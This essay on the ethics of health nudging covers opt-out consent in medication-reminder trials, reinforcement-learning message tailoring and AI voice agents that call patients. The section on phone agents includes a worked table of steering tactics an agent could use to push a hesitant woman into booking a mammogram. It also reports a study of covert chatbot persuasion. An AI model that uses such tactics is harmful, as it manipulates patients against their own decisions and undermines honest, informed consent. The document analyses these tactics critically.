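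Refusing did not always have the effect a patient might expect, either. At first, the researchers told patients that texting STOP would withdraw them from the study entirely. Under a revised sheet in December 2019, STOP only ended the messages, and the researchers continued to view the patient's records. They planned to phone patients who had already texted STOP and ask permission before applying the new rule to them, and to treat anyone who declined or could not be reached as fully withdrawn. But the protocol's sample text still invited patients to reply STOP "if you wish to withdraw from this study". The trial's analysis included all 456 patients in Shore-Plavec and colleagues' STOP group.

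Something similar happened to patients who had refused by post. In December 2020, the researchers proposed taking these patients' age, gender, race and ethnicity from their records to compare them with patients who had stayed in the study. The sheet mentioned this use from then on, but earlier patients had already refused without knowing about it.

Patients in the usual-care group had the fewest chances to object because they got no texts to answer with STOP. If they missed the letter, they would have had no other notice that researchers were following their prescriptions, hospital visits and survival.

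Ho and colleagues chose to enrol twenty times as many patients as the 476 they estimated they needed to detect a ten-point improvement. They had good scientific reasons, since they wanted to detect smaller effects and study subgroups, but they also wanted to test how well opt-out enrolment worked.

### Who refused

Ho and Bull studied 9,046 patients, comparing those who returned the opt-out form with those who did not. Patients who opted out were more likely to be older, white and non-Hispanic. Half of them filled in an optional survey about their reasons. Some worried about time, privacy or their health, while others disliked the technology or felt they didn't need a reminder. Only 6.9% gave distrust of the researchers as a reason, and patients who opted out generally expressed high trust in their clinicians and in research.

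Many patients who opted out by text did so weeks after the reminders began. Ho and Bull found that 8.3% of 5,707 patients had texted STOP, after a median of 83 days. In another presentation from the same year, Ho (2023) reported 8.5% and a median of 44 days for patients at Denver Health and the VA. The first series of reminders lasted ten days, so at least half of the patients who opted out did so after it ended, perhaps when the next series began or when a Covid-19 message arrived. Their early silence did not reliably indicate what they would think of the programme once they knew it.

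The final count was lower, at 456 of 6,948 patients (6.6%). The rates for different groups of patients can be calculated by combining Shore-Plavec and colleagues' figures with the group sizes in the JAMA paper.

| Patients in the message groups | Number | Texted STOP | Never replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish-speaking | 1,951 | 3.6% | 52.9% |
| All others | 4,997 | 7.7% | 53.1% |
| Hispanic | 3,415 | 4.4% | 55.8% |
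| Non-Hispanic | 3,479 | 8.7% | 50.6% |
| Black | 1,125 | 4.2% | 56.5% |
| White | 4,862 | 7.4% | 51.9% |
| Denver Health | 5,342 | 5.2% | 57.7% |
| VA | 902 | 8.8% | 34.7% |
| UCHealth | 704 | 14.2% | 41.2% |

Ho and Bull see the lower opt-out rates among Black, Hispanic and Spanish-speaking patients as good news. Trials often include too few people from these groups, so the results may not apply to them. Opt-out consent, which enrols everyone who does not object, could make trials more diverse if these patients stay in. About 49% of the Nudge participants were Hispanic.

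The opt-out design may explain only part of that figure. Denver Health supplied 77% of the patients, so the trial would have reached many Hispanic people under any enrolment method that did not deter them. Opt-out enrolment is also not always possible. *Study population consequences of the opt-in requirement for clinical trials* (Daugherty, Goodrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that federal rules required patients to opt in to a later trial of heart-health texts.

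A less comfortable explanation is that some patients found it harder to refuse, or did not understand that they could. Returning a postal form takes more effort than replying to a text, especially for someone who reads with difficulty. The VA sent its packets only in English. A patient who depends on a safety-net hospital may also hesitate to refuse a letter signed by one of its cardiologists, despite the sheet's assurance that refusing would not affect her care. In a South Carolina program that lets patients opt out of being contacted about research, white patients also refused more often than others. *Enhancing study recruitment through implementation of an opt-out, cold contact process* links this to the online portal, where most refusals were made and 68.7% of users were white.

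The text replies count somewhat against this explanation for Spanish speakers. They answered the messages as often as everyone else, and 17% of them replied in their own words, compared with 10% of other patients. People who can write to the system in Spanish can presumably also text STOP. Spanish speakers were also happier with the messages in the survey, though only 24 of them answered it. The case is less clear for Black and Hispanic patients as a whole, who replied a little less often than white and non-Hispanic patients. The health system may also matter, since the STOP rate at UCHealth was almost three times the rate at Denver Health.

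None of this shows why patients didn't return the forms. The researchers could have phoned a hundred patients from each group a week after the deadline and asked whether they remembered the letter and knew how to say no. If Spanish speakers had known this as often as everyone else, the optimistic reading would have much stronger support.

### Informing people and asking them

In *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent*, O'Rourke, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue that informing people is valuable even when nobody asks their permission, though researchers may assume that they need not tell patients anything once an ethics board waives consent. The group of ethicists and trial investigators, which includes Ho and Bull, uses the Nudge letter as one of its examples.

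O'Rourke and colleagues start from the idea that respecting people involves more than letting them decide. Surveys find that many people want to know when they are in a study, even one that does not need their consent, and telling them respects that wish. O'Rourke and colleagues also argue that people have an interest in understanding what they are part of. They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a machine gives someone floating in a tank the pleasant illusion of friendships and achievements. Most people would not want such a life, which suggests that we care about what we are really doing as well as how it feels. Similarly, a patient may care that the people reading her records are doing research as well as treating her, even if the research never harms her.

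Other reasons for telling patients about a study are more practical. A board judges risk for the whole group before the study starts, so it cannot foresee every patient's concerns, but patients who know about the study can raise their own. Telling them also lets them see what they have contributed, can win their cooperation, and makes them less likely to discover the research later and suspect a cover-up. O'Rourke and colleagues conclude that researchers should inform participants by default and justify any exception. They don't think everyone must be able to opt out, but they want a compelling reason whenever people cannot.

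Someone who believes that people always have a right to decide whether to join research will find a notice inadequate, because it does not let them decide. O'Rourke and colleagues deliberately leave that dispute aside. They also accept that informing people can change the behaviour a study is trying to measure, and can lead enough people to opt out that the results no longer represent everyone.

The first drawback may have occurred in Colorado. The information sheet warned every recipient that not taking medication as prescribed can lead to "increased medical risk or even death". Patients in the usual-care group read this too, and if it prompted some of them to refill, the texts would seem less effective than they were. The warning also shows a tension in the argument. O'Rourke and colleagues recommend explaining why a study is valuable, partly because people are then more willing to take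 part. A notice written to persuade patients may be accurate, but it also acts partly as a nudge.

Their examples of notices range from waiting-room posters that mention research in general to individual letters like the one in Colorado. They point out that a posted letter probably arrives, but the recipient may not read or understand it. They think a conversation with study staff is the most reliable method, though it would have been expensive for 13,444 people. The researchers could have improved on the letter more cheaply by repeating the essentials in the first text, when patients had a reason to pay attention. That would not have reached the usual-care group, but the researchers could have sent them a second letter.

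### Reminders at Kaiser Permanente

A larger trial of refill reminders, ADHERE-ASCVD, appeared in JAMA in August 2026. It covered 20,604 Kaiser Permanente members in Northern California who had diabetes or fatty deposits in their arteries. All had filled their prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, less than 80% of the time over the previous year. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Digital reminders increase statin prescription refills* (2026), everyone got the pharmacy's usual reminder. Three of the four groups also got a text, an email or a secure portal message that explained why regular use matters and how to order a refill.

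Within 14 days, 14.4% of patients who got the extra message had refilled their medication, compared with 12% of those who did not. That is about one additional refill for every 42 patients messaged. The researchers then sent a second message to three-quarters of the patients who still had not refilled. Of the patients who got this message, 13% refilled, compared with 10.4% of those who did not. Switching to a different channel made no difference.

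These results support the Colorado trial's early findings more than they contradict its later ones. In both trials, a simple message brought some late patients to the pharmacy sooner, but a 14-day measure cannot show whether they have more medication over a year. In an editorial quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *ADHERE-ASCVD, EMAIL-HF, Remote Exercise SWEDEHEART, VIRTUES ICD Showcase Digital Solutions* (2026), the cardiologist Luke Laffin calls the improvement modest and thinks the trial may matter more as a model for "iterative experimentation at scale" within a health system.

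Neither Kaiser Permanente's announcement nor the American College of Cardiology's account mentions whether anyone told members about the experiment, asked for their consent or let them opt out. The extra messages carried little risk, and members who received them could see what Kaiser Permanente wanted them to do. But the messages did not show that other members were getting different versions, or that researchers were counting refills.

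O'Rourke and colleagues hold that low risk may excuse researchers from asking a patient's permission but does not justify keeping the patient uninformed. Laffin's model strengthens their case, because a member of a health system that experiments continually may be in several trials a year. Members would soon stop reading a separate letter about each trial. The system could instead tell members when they join that it compares different reminders, keep a public list of current trials, and let them opt out of all of them at once.

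## Text messages chosen by a learning algorithm

In the Colorado trial, the researchers decided in advance what each group of patients would receive. Adaptive nudging leaves part of that decision to software that learns from each patient's behaviour. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of REINFORCE, a trial of this approach at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

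### How the software chose each text

The trial enrolled 60 people with type 2 diabetes whose blood sugar was above the recommended range. They gave written consent and kept their diabetes pills in electronic bottles that recorded each opening. For six months, 29 of them got a text almost every day. The other 31 got only an introduction and occasional notes about keeping the bottles connected.

The software used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, gets a score called a reward for each, and shifts towards those that score best. In REINFORCE, the reward was the share of the previous day's doses that the patient had taken, according to the bottle. If a disconnected bottle supplied no data within two days, the software scored that text as 0, even if the patient had taken every pill.

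The software could vary five features of a text. It could stress the benefits of taking the pills, the dangers of skipping them, or neither. It could report how many days in the past week the patient had taken them, mention her loved ones, or ask a question for her to reflect on. It could also choose between a reminder and information. The researchers had written 128 texts covering 47 combinations of these features. Each day the software predicted which features would earn the highest reward from a patient, then sent her a random text with those features. It based the prediction on her age, race, education, employment and marital status, among other things, and on how recently she had received a text with each feature.

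The researchers planned for the software to choose one text in ten at random, because a program that always sent the text with the best record would soon stop collecting data on the others. The other nine in ten came from a weighted draw that favored features with higher predicted rewards.

A hypothetical example shows why the random choices matter. Suppose a system has two texts for one patient, a warning that untreated diabetes damages the eyes and an encouraging text that says the pills help protect the eyes. It sends each text ten times in the first 20 days. The warnings work better, so the system starts sending them four days in five and the encouraging text on the fifth. But the patient is growing tired of the warnings, which now work only half the time, while the encouraging text has begun to work four times in five.

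| Constructed example | Pills taken after a warning | Pills taken after encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–20 | 7 of 10 days | 5 of 10 days |
| Days 21–45 | 10 of 20 days | 4 of 5 days |
| Total | 17 of 30 days (57%) | 9 of 15 days (60%) |

By day 45 the encouraging text has the higher success rate, and the system switches to it. If the system had sent only warnings after day 20, it would never have switched. The warnings' overall success rate would have fallen towards 50% but not below it, and the encouraging text would have stayed at 50%, its rate from the first 20 days.

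Four good days out of five could easily be luck. Software can reduce this problem by pooling data from many patients, as REINFORCE did, but then the text that one patient gets depends partly on how others behaved. Another drawback is that on trial days the system sends a text that it rates as less likely to work. *Between Empowerment and Manipulation* (Sax, 2021), a dissertation on commercial health apps, describes digital environments that can run continuous experiments on their users, who often have little idea of what is going on.

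### Whether the learning helps

Average adherence over the six months was 74.3% in the text group and 67.7% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Lauffenburger and colleagues estimated the effect at 13.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1), about twice the unadjusted gap. The adjustment has a rationale, since more patients in the text group had little formal education or several medications to manage, and both affect adherence. But adherence varied so much between patients that chance could easily produce the unadjusted gap in a trial this small, and the researchers had originally planned to adjust for such differences only in a secondary analysis.

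Even if the effect is real, the learning may not have caused it, because the control group got no reminders to take their pills. Any daily text might have worked as well, as plain reminders did in Colorado. Lauffenburger and colleagues point to two signs that the software improved over time: its choice of features explained a growing share of the variation in pill taking, and it moved from warnings towards positive framing. However, in an exploratory analysis, 16 of the 29 patients responded about equally well to every kind of text, which would leave little to gain from personalising their messages. A follow-up trial, *Refinement and Adaption of Reinforcement Learning to Personalize Behavioral Messaging*, is designed to compare the learning system with untailored daily texts.

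ENCOURAGE also compared personalised nudges with none, in a randomised trial of 182 patients at American cardiology clinics who had a medical reason to take statins. Machine learning set the content, timing, frequency and channel of each nudge, using a psychological questionnaire, social and demographic data and a score for the patient's risk of death. The nudged patients had medication available on more days over the year, but the trial found no significant difference in a combined count of deaths, heart attacks, strokes and procedures to reopen arteries. The review *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* cites ENCOURAGE as an example of nudging with little human input. It also describes TEXTMEDS, an Australian trial of 1,424 patients in which customised texts had no effect on adherence after a year.

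Two much larger trials tested learning software against random messages, though not on medication. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports on PEARL, a trial Google ran among users of its Fitbit activity trackers. The software sent a daily nudge to walk more, choosing among six themes and two times of day. Behavioural scientists wrote most of the messages, and language models wrote another five to ten per theme, which experts checked. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial of StayWell, a 60-day programme of texts for people interested in mental health support.

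| Trial | People analysed | What guided the choice of message | Compared with no tailored messages | Compared with random messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 60 patients with diabetes | Doses taken | 13.6 points higher adherence, after adjustment | Not tested |
| ENCOURAGE | 182 heart patients | Questionnaire, personal and health data | Medication available on 74.2% of days, against 63.9% | Not tested |
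| PEARL | 7,711 Fitbit users | Steps in the next 24 hours | 210 more steps a day in month two | 147 more steps a day in month two, not significant |
| StayWell | 1,121 adults | The person's own mood ratings | No significant difference in symptoms | No significant difference in symptoms |

PEARL gives the best evidence that messages chosen by a learning algorithm work better than messages chosen at random. In the first month, the algorithm group walked 218 more steps a day than the random group, a statistically significant difference. By the second month, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The analysis left out 43% of the people enrolled, many because they withdrew or recorded too few steps, so the results describe people who kept wearing the device.

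### The hypernudge

Objections to nudging usually concern a fixed design. Anyone could read the New Jersey flu-shot letter, for example, and argue about whether it was fair. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) argues in *'Hypernudge'* that constantly updated, personalised influence raises further concerns. A speed hump slows every driver in the same way, whereas a navigation app works out a new route from the driver's current location when she ignores its suggestion.

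According to Yeung, a hypernudge uses data in three ways. It adjusts what a person sees in response to her behaviour, gives the operator data to store and reuse, and adjusts further as trends emerge across the population. REINFORCE did all three on a small scale. After the trial, the researchers sorted patients by the kinds of text they had responded to, hoping to give future programmes a better starting point.

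Continuous adjustment makes it harder for an influence to pass Saghai's test, because a patient may not notice that it conflicts with her goals. A letter has no further effect once she ignores it, but if she ignores an adaptive text and doesn't take her pills, the software records a failure and may appeal to her family instead of her health the next morning. She can't tell from a text that the software is mentioning her children because this worked last week. To notice the conflict, she would have to spot a pattern over weeks of messages.

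An ethics board could read all 128 REINFORCE texts beforehand, but neither the board nor the researchers could have told a patient which of them she would receive in month four. If the software sent her several warnings in a row during a bad fortnight, no member of staff would have decided to send them.

Yeung also calls hypernudging extraordinarily strong, but the trials give less support for this claim. Google is one of Yeung's main examples of a company that can hypernudge people. In PEARL, Google had detailed data on its users' walking, weight and age, yet users who received messages chosen by its software walked only about 150 to 220 more steps a day than those who received random messages. A person may still object to an influence she cannot understand, even if its average effect is weak.

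*Nudging Using Autonomous Agents* (Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov, 2024) goes further, arguing that when software adapts on its own, the user "lacks the agency to withdraw consent". This is too strong for these trials, since StayWell participants could text STOP and PEARL participants could turn off notifications. But a patient may want a daily reminder without the software studying what influences her. Letting her quit is a poor substitute for offering her an ordinary reminder, which a provider could easily do.

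### Whose goals the reward measures

A defender of adaptive nudging can reply that sending tailored messages shows patients more respect than sending everyone the same text. Someone who finds warnings upsetting may get fewer of them, and someone who simply forgets may get a plain reminder. Tailoring brings the messages closer to the patient's own goals only if the algorithm's reward measures those goals.

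Suppose that two patients in a programme like REINFORCE do not open their pill bottles. One intends to take her pills but forgets. The other has decided to stop until she can ask her doctor about the nausea they cause. The software records a zero for both and searches for a text that will get them to open the bottle. This helps the patient who forgot, but for the other it is a search for whatever will overcome her decision. If she opens the bottle after a text that mentions her grandchildren, the software records a success. A warning that frightened her into taking the pills would earn the same reward, because the reward does not measure distress.

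StayWell asked participants in a daily text to rate their mood from 1 to 9. The software used these ratings as its reward and tried to choose messages that would raise them. It could also send no advice on a given day. Using participants' ratings gives them more say over what counts as success, although mood is an imperfect guide to their values. Advice to have a difficult conversation, for example, may benefit them but lower their mood that afternoon. The trial provides little evidence about how well such a reward works, because the software seems to have barely tailored its messages. Over 60 days, the learning and random groups both averaged about eight messages from each category.

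PEARL let people give each nudge a thumbs up or down, but the software used these ratings only as one input among many and still aimed to maximise steps. A user who disliked a type of message could therefore keep getting it because she walked more afterwards. In the exit survey, 37% of respondents in the learning group rated the nudges' customisation and relevance favourably, compared with 27% in the random group. However, few people answered the survey, and 11% of respondents in the control group also gave a favourable rating, despite having received no nudges.

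A provider could ask patients what they want. The software in *Improving adherence to an online intervention for low mood*, a 2025 pilot trial, starts with participants' preferences for types of message, then uses their mood ratings. PEARL tested a similar approach by matching one group's nudges to the obstacles to exercise they had reported at the start. This kind of tailoring was the easiest for people to understand, but the group did not do detectably better than the random one. The tailoring that did help, for a month, relied on patterns that people could not see.

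The software could still use patients' stated goals to decide when to try to persuade them. A medication programme could ask each patient whether she wants help remembering her pills, and treat pill taking as the reward only if she says yes. It would offer a patient who is unsure about the drug a conversation with a pharmacist. The programme might then report lower adherence, partly because it had stopped trying to change some patients' decisions.

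### Consent to a system that changes

As REINFORCE went on, more patients received positive framing and mentions of loved ones. Their initial consent can cover such changes if they knew software would vary the texts in these ways. Patients often agree to a process without knowing every step, as when a physiotherapist adjusts their exercises from week to week.

Consent to the original programme would not cover a change in the algorithm's reward from pill taking to fewer calls to the clinic, the use of location data from patients' phones, or new texts written by a language model, even if the messages still came from the same number. The Covid-19 messages in Colorado were a change of this kind, although people rather than software decided to send them. Yeung similarly argues that companies typically ask people to accept future uses of their data that they could not reasonably have foreseen.

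Al-Anezi (2026) interviewed 24 professionals about Tawakkalna, a Saudi government app, for *The role of behavioral nudges in sustaining public health engagement*. The app began as a Covid-19 tool for movement permits and vaccination and now offers more than 1,000 services, including medication and screening reminders. Several interviewees worried about "implicit consent drift", in which users forget what they first agreed to while the app continues to use their data. One warned that adaptive nudging can become "hidden personalization" without anyone intending it.

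These worries come from experts, and the study did not ask users what they remembered. Tawakkalna is also unusual because many people first installed it to comply with pandemic rules, so their agreement may not have been fully voluntary. Despite their worries, most of the experts favoured AI that adjusts the tone and frequency of nudges to users' behaviour and emotions, which would give users even more to keep track of.

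Some participants proposed renewing consent periodically. This would remind people of what they had accepted, but they would soon start dismissing a request that came every few months. Yeung doubts that notices protect people, because most don't read or understand them. Nebeker's *In the digital health era can we do better* argues that consent should be "a conversation, not a transaction". A routine visit would be a natural time for that conversation. Between visits, a provider could ask again whenever it changes the reward, the data or the kinds of message. If a patient doesn't answer, the provider could return to plain reminders, so that she keeps the help she already had without her silence being treated as consent to the new system.

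Limits on the messages themselves protect even patients who never read a notice. With a fixed library like REINFORCE's, a provider can publish every text and let patients rule out some kinds, such as warnings or mentions of family. Patients can also help choose the messages in the library. In *Rapid Development and Testing of Behavioral Text Message Reminders for Antidepressant Adherence*, 181 people taking antidepressants rated how helpful they found a selection of 83 draft reminders, about half of them written by AI. A provider should also cap how often a patient gets each kind of text, since a warning that is fair once may be oppressive if it arrives every morning for a month.

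Such limits are harder to set when a language model writes each message as it is sent, and harder still when the model can hold a conversation. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a compromise in which learning software picks the type of message and a language model writes it. The provider can then restrict the types, though it cannot read every sentence in advance. Santilli, Alipour and Tourchi Moghaddam (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning*, add a separate component that checks every message before a user sees it. One software architect who reviewed the design liked this separation because it makes the check testable. Another worried that an update to the language model could change how the system classifies people, and so how it treats them, even if the operator changed nothing. The researchers tried the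 system with 15 people and focused on their home energy use, so the trial does not show that the check would catch a manipulative message to a patient.

Almost half of the Tawakkalna experts thought that telling users why they received a nudge would make them less likely to feel manipulated. This calls for caution, because a soothing explanation could have the same effect without being true. "We sent this because your health matters to us" doesn't tell the patient why the algorithm chose that message. An honest explanation might be, "You have taken your pills more often after messages about your family, so we sent another." The patient could then consider Kiener's question for herself and judge whether the nudger could justify the influence to her. Some patients would be grateful, and others would ask for the messages to stop.

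Accurate explanations may be difficult to produce. In PEARL, users' weight and age were among the inputs that most influenced the software's choices, and few people would like to be told that they got a message because of their weight or age. For the texts that REINFORCE chose at random, the true explanation would have been that the software was testing what worked. A provider can reasonably ask patients to accept such tests, but should tell them before the first text that some messages will be experiments.

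## AI agents that telephone and message patients

The learning systems in Boston and at Google mostly chose from prewritten messages. An AI agent composes what it says during the conversation, by phone or in writing, and can book a visit or pass the patient to staff. Some agents answer patients who call the provider, while others contact patients who have not asked for anything.

Amazon Connect Health uses AI agents to answer patients' calls. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, expanded it in November 2026 so that a patient can book an appointment, request a refill and ask about parking in one call at any hour. AWS says that the agents give no clinical advice and transfer callers who have urgent concerns, become frustrated or ask for a person (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*). AWS also reports that calls at UC San Diego Health,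 which had averaged four minutes, became about a minute shorter, and that the share of callers who gave up before getting through fell by 30%. The time saved came from automating identity checks, so it is not evidence of how well the newer functions work.

At the Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina, an AI agent called Sage answers calls to the line where nurses assess patients' symptoms. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that the institute is extending it to all eight sites after a pilot. The share of calls going straight to nurses fell from 75% to 26%, and the agent is projected to save 7,200 staff hours a year, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*. Yesil, a physician, warns that fewer calls to nurses do not mean safer decisions. In a patient on chemotherapy, a slight fever can signal a life-threatening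 infection, and the agent has to recognize this.

The AI company Sierra sells an agent that contacts patients who are overdue for a mammogram. It asks when they are free, checks nearby clinics and follows up with an appointment and reminders. Co-founder Clay Bavor said in November 2026 that the agent had doubled bookings in one outreach effort. Health Data Management notes in *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) that he did not name the provider or say how many women went on to have a mammogram. Sierra charges its customers only when an agent achieves an agreed result, such as a booked appointment. If the agreed result is a booking, Sierra earns nothing when a patient makes a well-informed decision to decline.

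Some women book a mammogram but do not have one. *Organizational Determinants, Outcomes Related to Participation and Adherence*, a review of cancer screening programmes, describes an American programme in which learning software sent up to 40 emails each to 139,164 women. About 25% booked a mammogram and 22% attended, so about one in eight bookings was missed or cancelled. The share can be larger. In a trial at a Veterans Affairs medical centre, researchers automatically referred half of the women for a mammogram, and the other half got an automated call offering one. Radiology Business reports no significant difference in completed mammograms after 100 days, but more cancellations among the women referred automatically.

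### Screening calls in two languages

Bhimani, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities*, studied a voice agent that offered patients a stool test for colon cancer. WellSpan Health, a health system in Pennsylvania and Maryland, used the agent in September 2024 to call 1,878 patients who were due for screening and had no active online account. The agent, named Ana, found out which language the patient preferred, explained the test, answered questions and offered to send a kit. The researchers later compared Spanish-speaking with English-speaking patients.

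| | Spanish-speaking | English-speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Patients called | 517 | 1,361 |
| Reached | 69.6% | 53.0% |
| Average length of call | 6.05 minutes | 4.03 minutes |
| Agreed to receive a kit | 18.2% | 7.1% |
| Agreed, as a share of those reached (calculated) | About 26% | About 13% |

Spanish speakers were easier to reach, but that explains only a small part of the gap, since they were also twice as likely to agree once on the phone. They may have had fewer earlier offers of screening in Spanish. Bhimani and colleagues found that the difference persisted after they adjusted for age, sex, location and call length. Adjusting for call length is questionable, because patients who accept a kit presumably stay on the line to arrange it, so agreeing may lengthen the call.

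Everyone in the study got a call from the agent, so the study cannot show whether the calls increased screening or whether a bilingual nurse would have done better. The researchers also had no data on how many patients returned their kits. In the Azores, where the screening programme sends kits only to residents who consent, one in five people who accept a kit never return it. If the same share of WellSpan's 191 kits was never returned, about 153 patients, or 8% of those on the list, completed the test. Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent, funded the study and employs nine of its twelve authors.

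The study needed no ethics review or patient consent because the researchers analysed only anonymised records, and federal rules do not treat that as research on people. But Ana had spoken with about a thousand of those patients. The exemption covered the analysis of the calls, not whether WellSpan should have asked for consent before making them.

Trials of older methods provide better evidence that phone conversations increase screening. In a Boston trial summarised in *Interventions in Primary Care to Improve Cervical Cancer Screening*, 29.2% of patients who got phone calls with an offer to schedule had a Pap test, compared with 21.4% under usual care. Letters and emails did not do significantly better than usual care. Goiana-da-Silva, Tude-Graça and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing conversational generative artificial intelligence and natural language processing*, cite a trial in Catalonia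 in which a short phone conversation before the invitation letter raised participation by 10.7 percentage points. They propose AI callers for the Azores, but acknowledge that no study they cite has tested whether a generative voice agent gets more people to answer invitations or return kits.

### How a conversation steers

An AI agent on the phone can find out why a patient hesitates, answer her, offer a time and ask again within a couple of minutes, whereas a text message is a single attempt. A trial included in the review *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions to Increase Preventive Care Uptake* suggests that tailored answers may matter. Among Chinese American women aged 65 or over, 51% reported having a mammogram after phone counselling about their own obstacles, compared with 25% of those who got a brochure.

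An agent's manner can also influence a patient. Ellipsis Health's executives say that their agent, Sage, adjusts its tone to a patient's emotional state and that this ensures engagement and "behavior change", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Ellipsis Health banks $45M for AI care manager*. HealthEdge (2026), which supplies software to health insurers, markets Sage as "virtual nursing". A patient who thinks she is talking to a nurse may find it harder to refuse. A duty to disclose that the caller is an AI would correct her belief, but she might still respond to the sympathetic voice.

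Suppose an agent calls a 58-year-old woman who is overdue for a mammogram. Her last one hurt, and she has not decided whether to have another. The provider has set up the agent to book as many mammograms as it can. Current agents could carry out each step of this call.

| Point in the call | What the agent does | How this steers her |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Gives a first name and says it is calling from her doctor's office | Borrows her doctor's authority and makes it feel rude to hang up |
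| First question | Asks whether mornings or afternoons suit her | Skips the question of whether she wants a mammogram |
| She mentions that work is busy | Offers 7.40 on Thursday at a clinic near her office | Saves her effort, and gives her a specific offer to turn down |
| She mentions the pain | Explains that the pressure lasts seconds and that she can ask staff to stop | Answers her worry, using only facts that favour going |
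| She asks for time to think | Offers to hold the slot, which she can cancel later | Turns her hesitation into an opt-out appointment |
| If she refuses | Records her reason and schedules another call in 90 days | Treats her refusal as temporary |

The last step is based on how CallSphere, a company that sells voice agents, describes its product. CallSphere's agent also offers written information to patients who decline, and its software flags patients who sound distressed so that staff can contact them. An agent might also keep a record of earlier conversations, a feature examined in *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*. It could then open the next call by answering the objection that ended the last one.

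Some of this steering helps the patient decide. The answer about pain addresses her reason for hesitating, which no standard reminder could do. It would be fair if the agent told her as readily about false alarms. Offering a slot near her office saves her effort, which is probably also why booked vaccination appointments work. The question about mornings or afternoons is harder to defend by Kiener's test, because the provider would have to tell her, "We asked about times so that you would not stop to consider whether to go."

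Saghai's condition that an influence should be easy to resist is also harder to meet on the phone. A patient can ignore a letter, but in this call she has to refuse aloud, possibly several times, and the agent has a reply to each refusal. She can hang up, but people who find that difficult are the most likely to end up with an appointment they do not want.

In one respect, a call is better for autonomy than a letter or a text, because the agent can ask for a clear yes or no instead of leaving the provider to interpret silence. It can also discover a preference the provider had not allowed for. The woman who dreaded colonoscopy but would gladly have done a stool test could have said so, and an agent allowed to offer either test could have sent her a kit. To get these benefits, the provider would have to tell the agent to ask first whether the patient wants the test, give her time to think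 without reserving a slot, and stop calling if she says no.

*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) found that addressing what patients already believe can change which advice they accept. The researchers showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot transcripts about a cold, a child's diarrhoea and a headache. One chatbot followed clinical guidelines, and the other recommended treatments that Indian doctors often overuse, such as antibiotics for a cold. Most participants preferred the second. When another 100 people saw guideline advice that began by explaining, for example, that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds, preferences shifted towards it. The researchers call this explanation a nudge, but it is closer to persuasion because it gives patients a reason they can weigh. The participants were judging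 advice to an imaginary patient, and might have been more attached to antibiotics if they had been ill themselves.

### Evidence from politics and fundraising

The best experiments on how well AI persuades people concern political opinions and donations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to change others' views on British policy in written conversations. The AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

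The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and few patients would listen that long on the phone. A voice agent therefore probably loses much of its advantage over a skilled human caller. But it could still be as persuasive as a coached debater, and a provider could have it call every overdue patient in a week. An agent that messages patients keeps the advantage of speed and length if they read its replies.

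Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of hiding persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They assigned 3,160 Americans to different versions of a chatbot. For eight weeks, one version argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved support for a specific payment by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, although a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and then a single conversation in which it openly argued against their view moved their support by 21 points.

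The hidden persuasion had a weak effect largely because it rarely happened. After five weeks, only a third of the users assigned to it had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues then added suggested topics and an economics story to everyone's home page, but 40% still never encountered the subject.

A provider's outreach agent does not have this problem because it calls about the mammogram, so every conversation is on the subject. In this respect, outreach resembles the open conversation, which had a 21-point effect. The hidden version is closer to an agent that answers a question about parking and adds a remark about flu shots. Such an agent would have many more natural chances to bring up the subject than a general chatbot, because people who call a clinic are already thinking about their health. It would also have no need to hide its purpose, since it could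 tell callers that they are due for a flu shot.

In other respects, the 21 points probably overstate what an agent could do in healthcare. Velez and colleagues paid people to take part, whereas patients can ignore a call. At WellSpan, nearly half of the English speakers did not answer, and about seven in eight of those who did turned down the kit. The researchers also measured opinion immediately after the conversation, while a patient has to keep an appointment weeks later. The donation experiment is closer to booking an appointment, since people can do either before the conversation ends, but it provides no evidence about whether patients would turn up.

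The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. Many patients who are overdue for screening already approve of it but have put it off, so an agent has little opinion to change and may help most by finding a convenient time. Other patients have strong feelings about their own bodies and may be harder to persuade than people discussing economic policy. But an agent that speaks for a patient's doctor and knows her record has an authority that no political chatbot has. None of these experiments tested the effect of that authority, which could make both honest and misleading recommendations more effective.

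### Agents that give way

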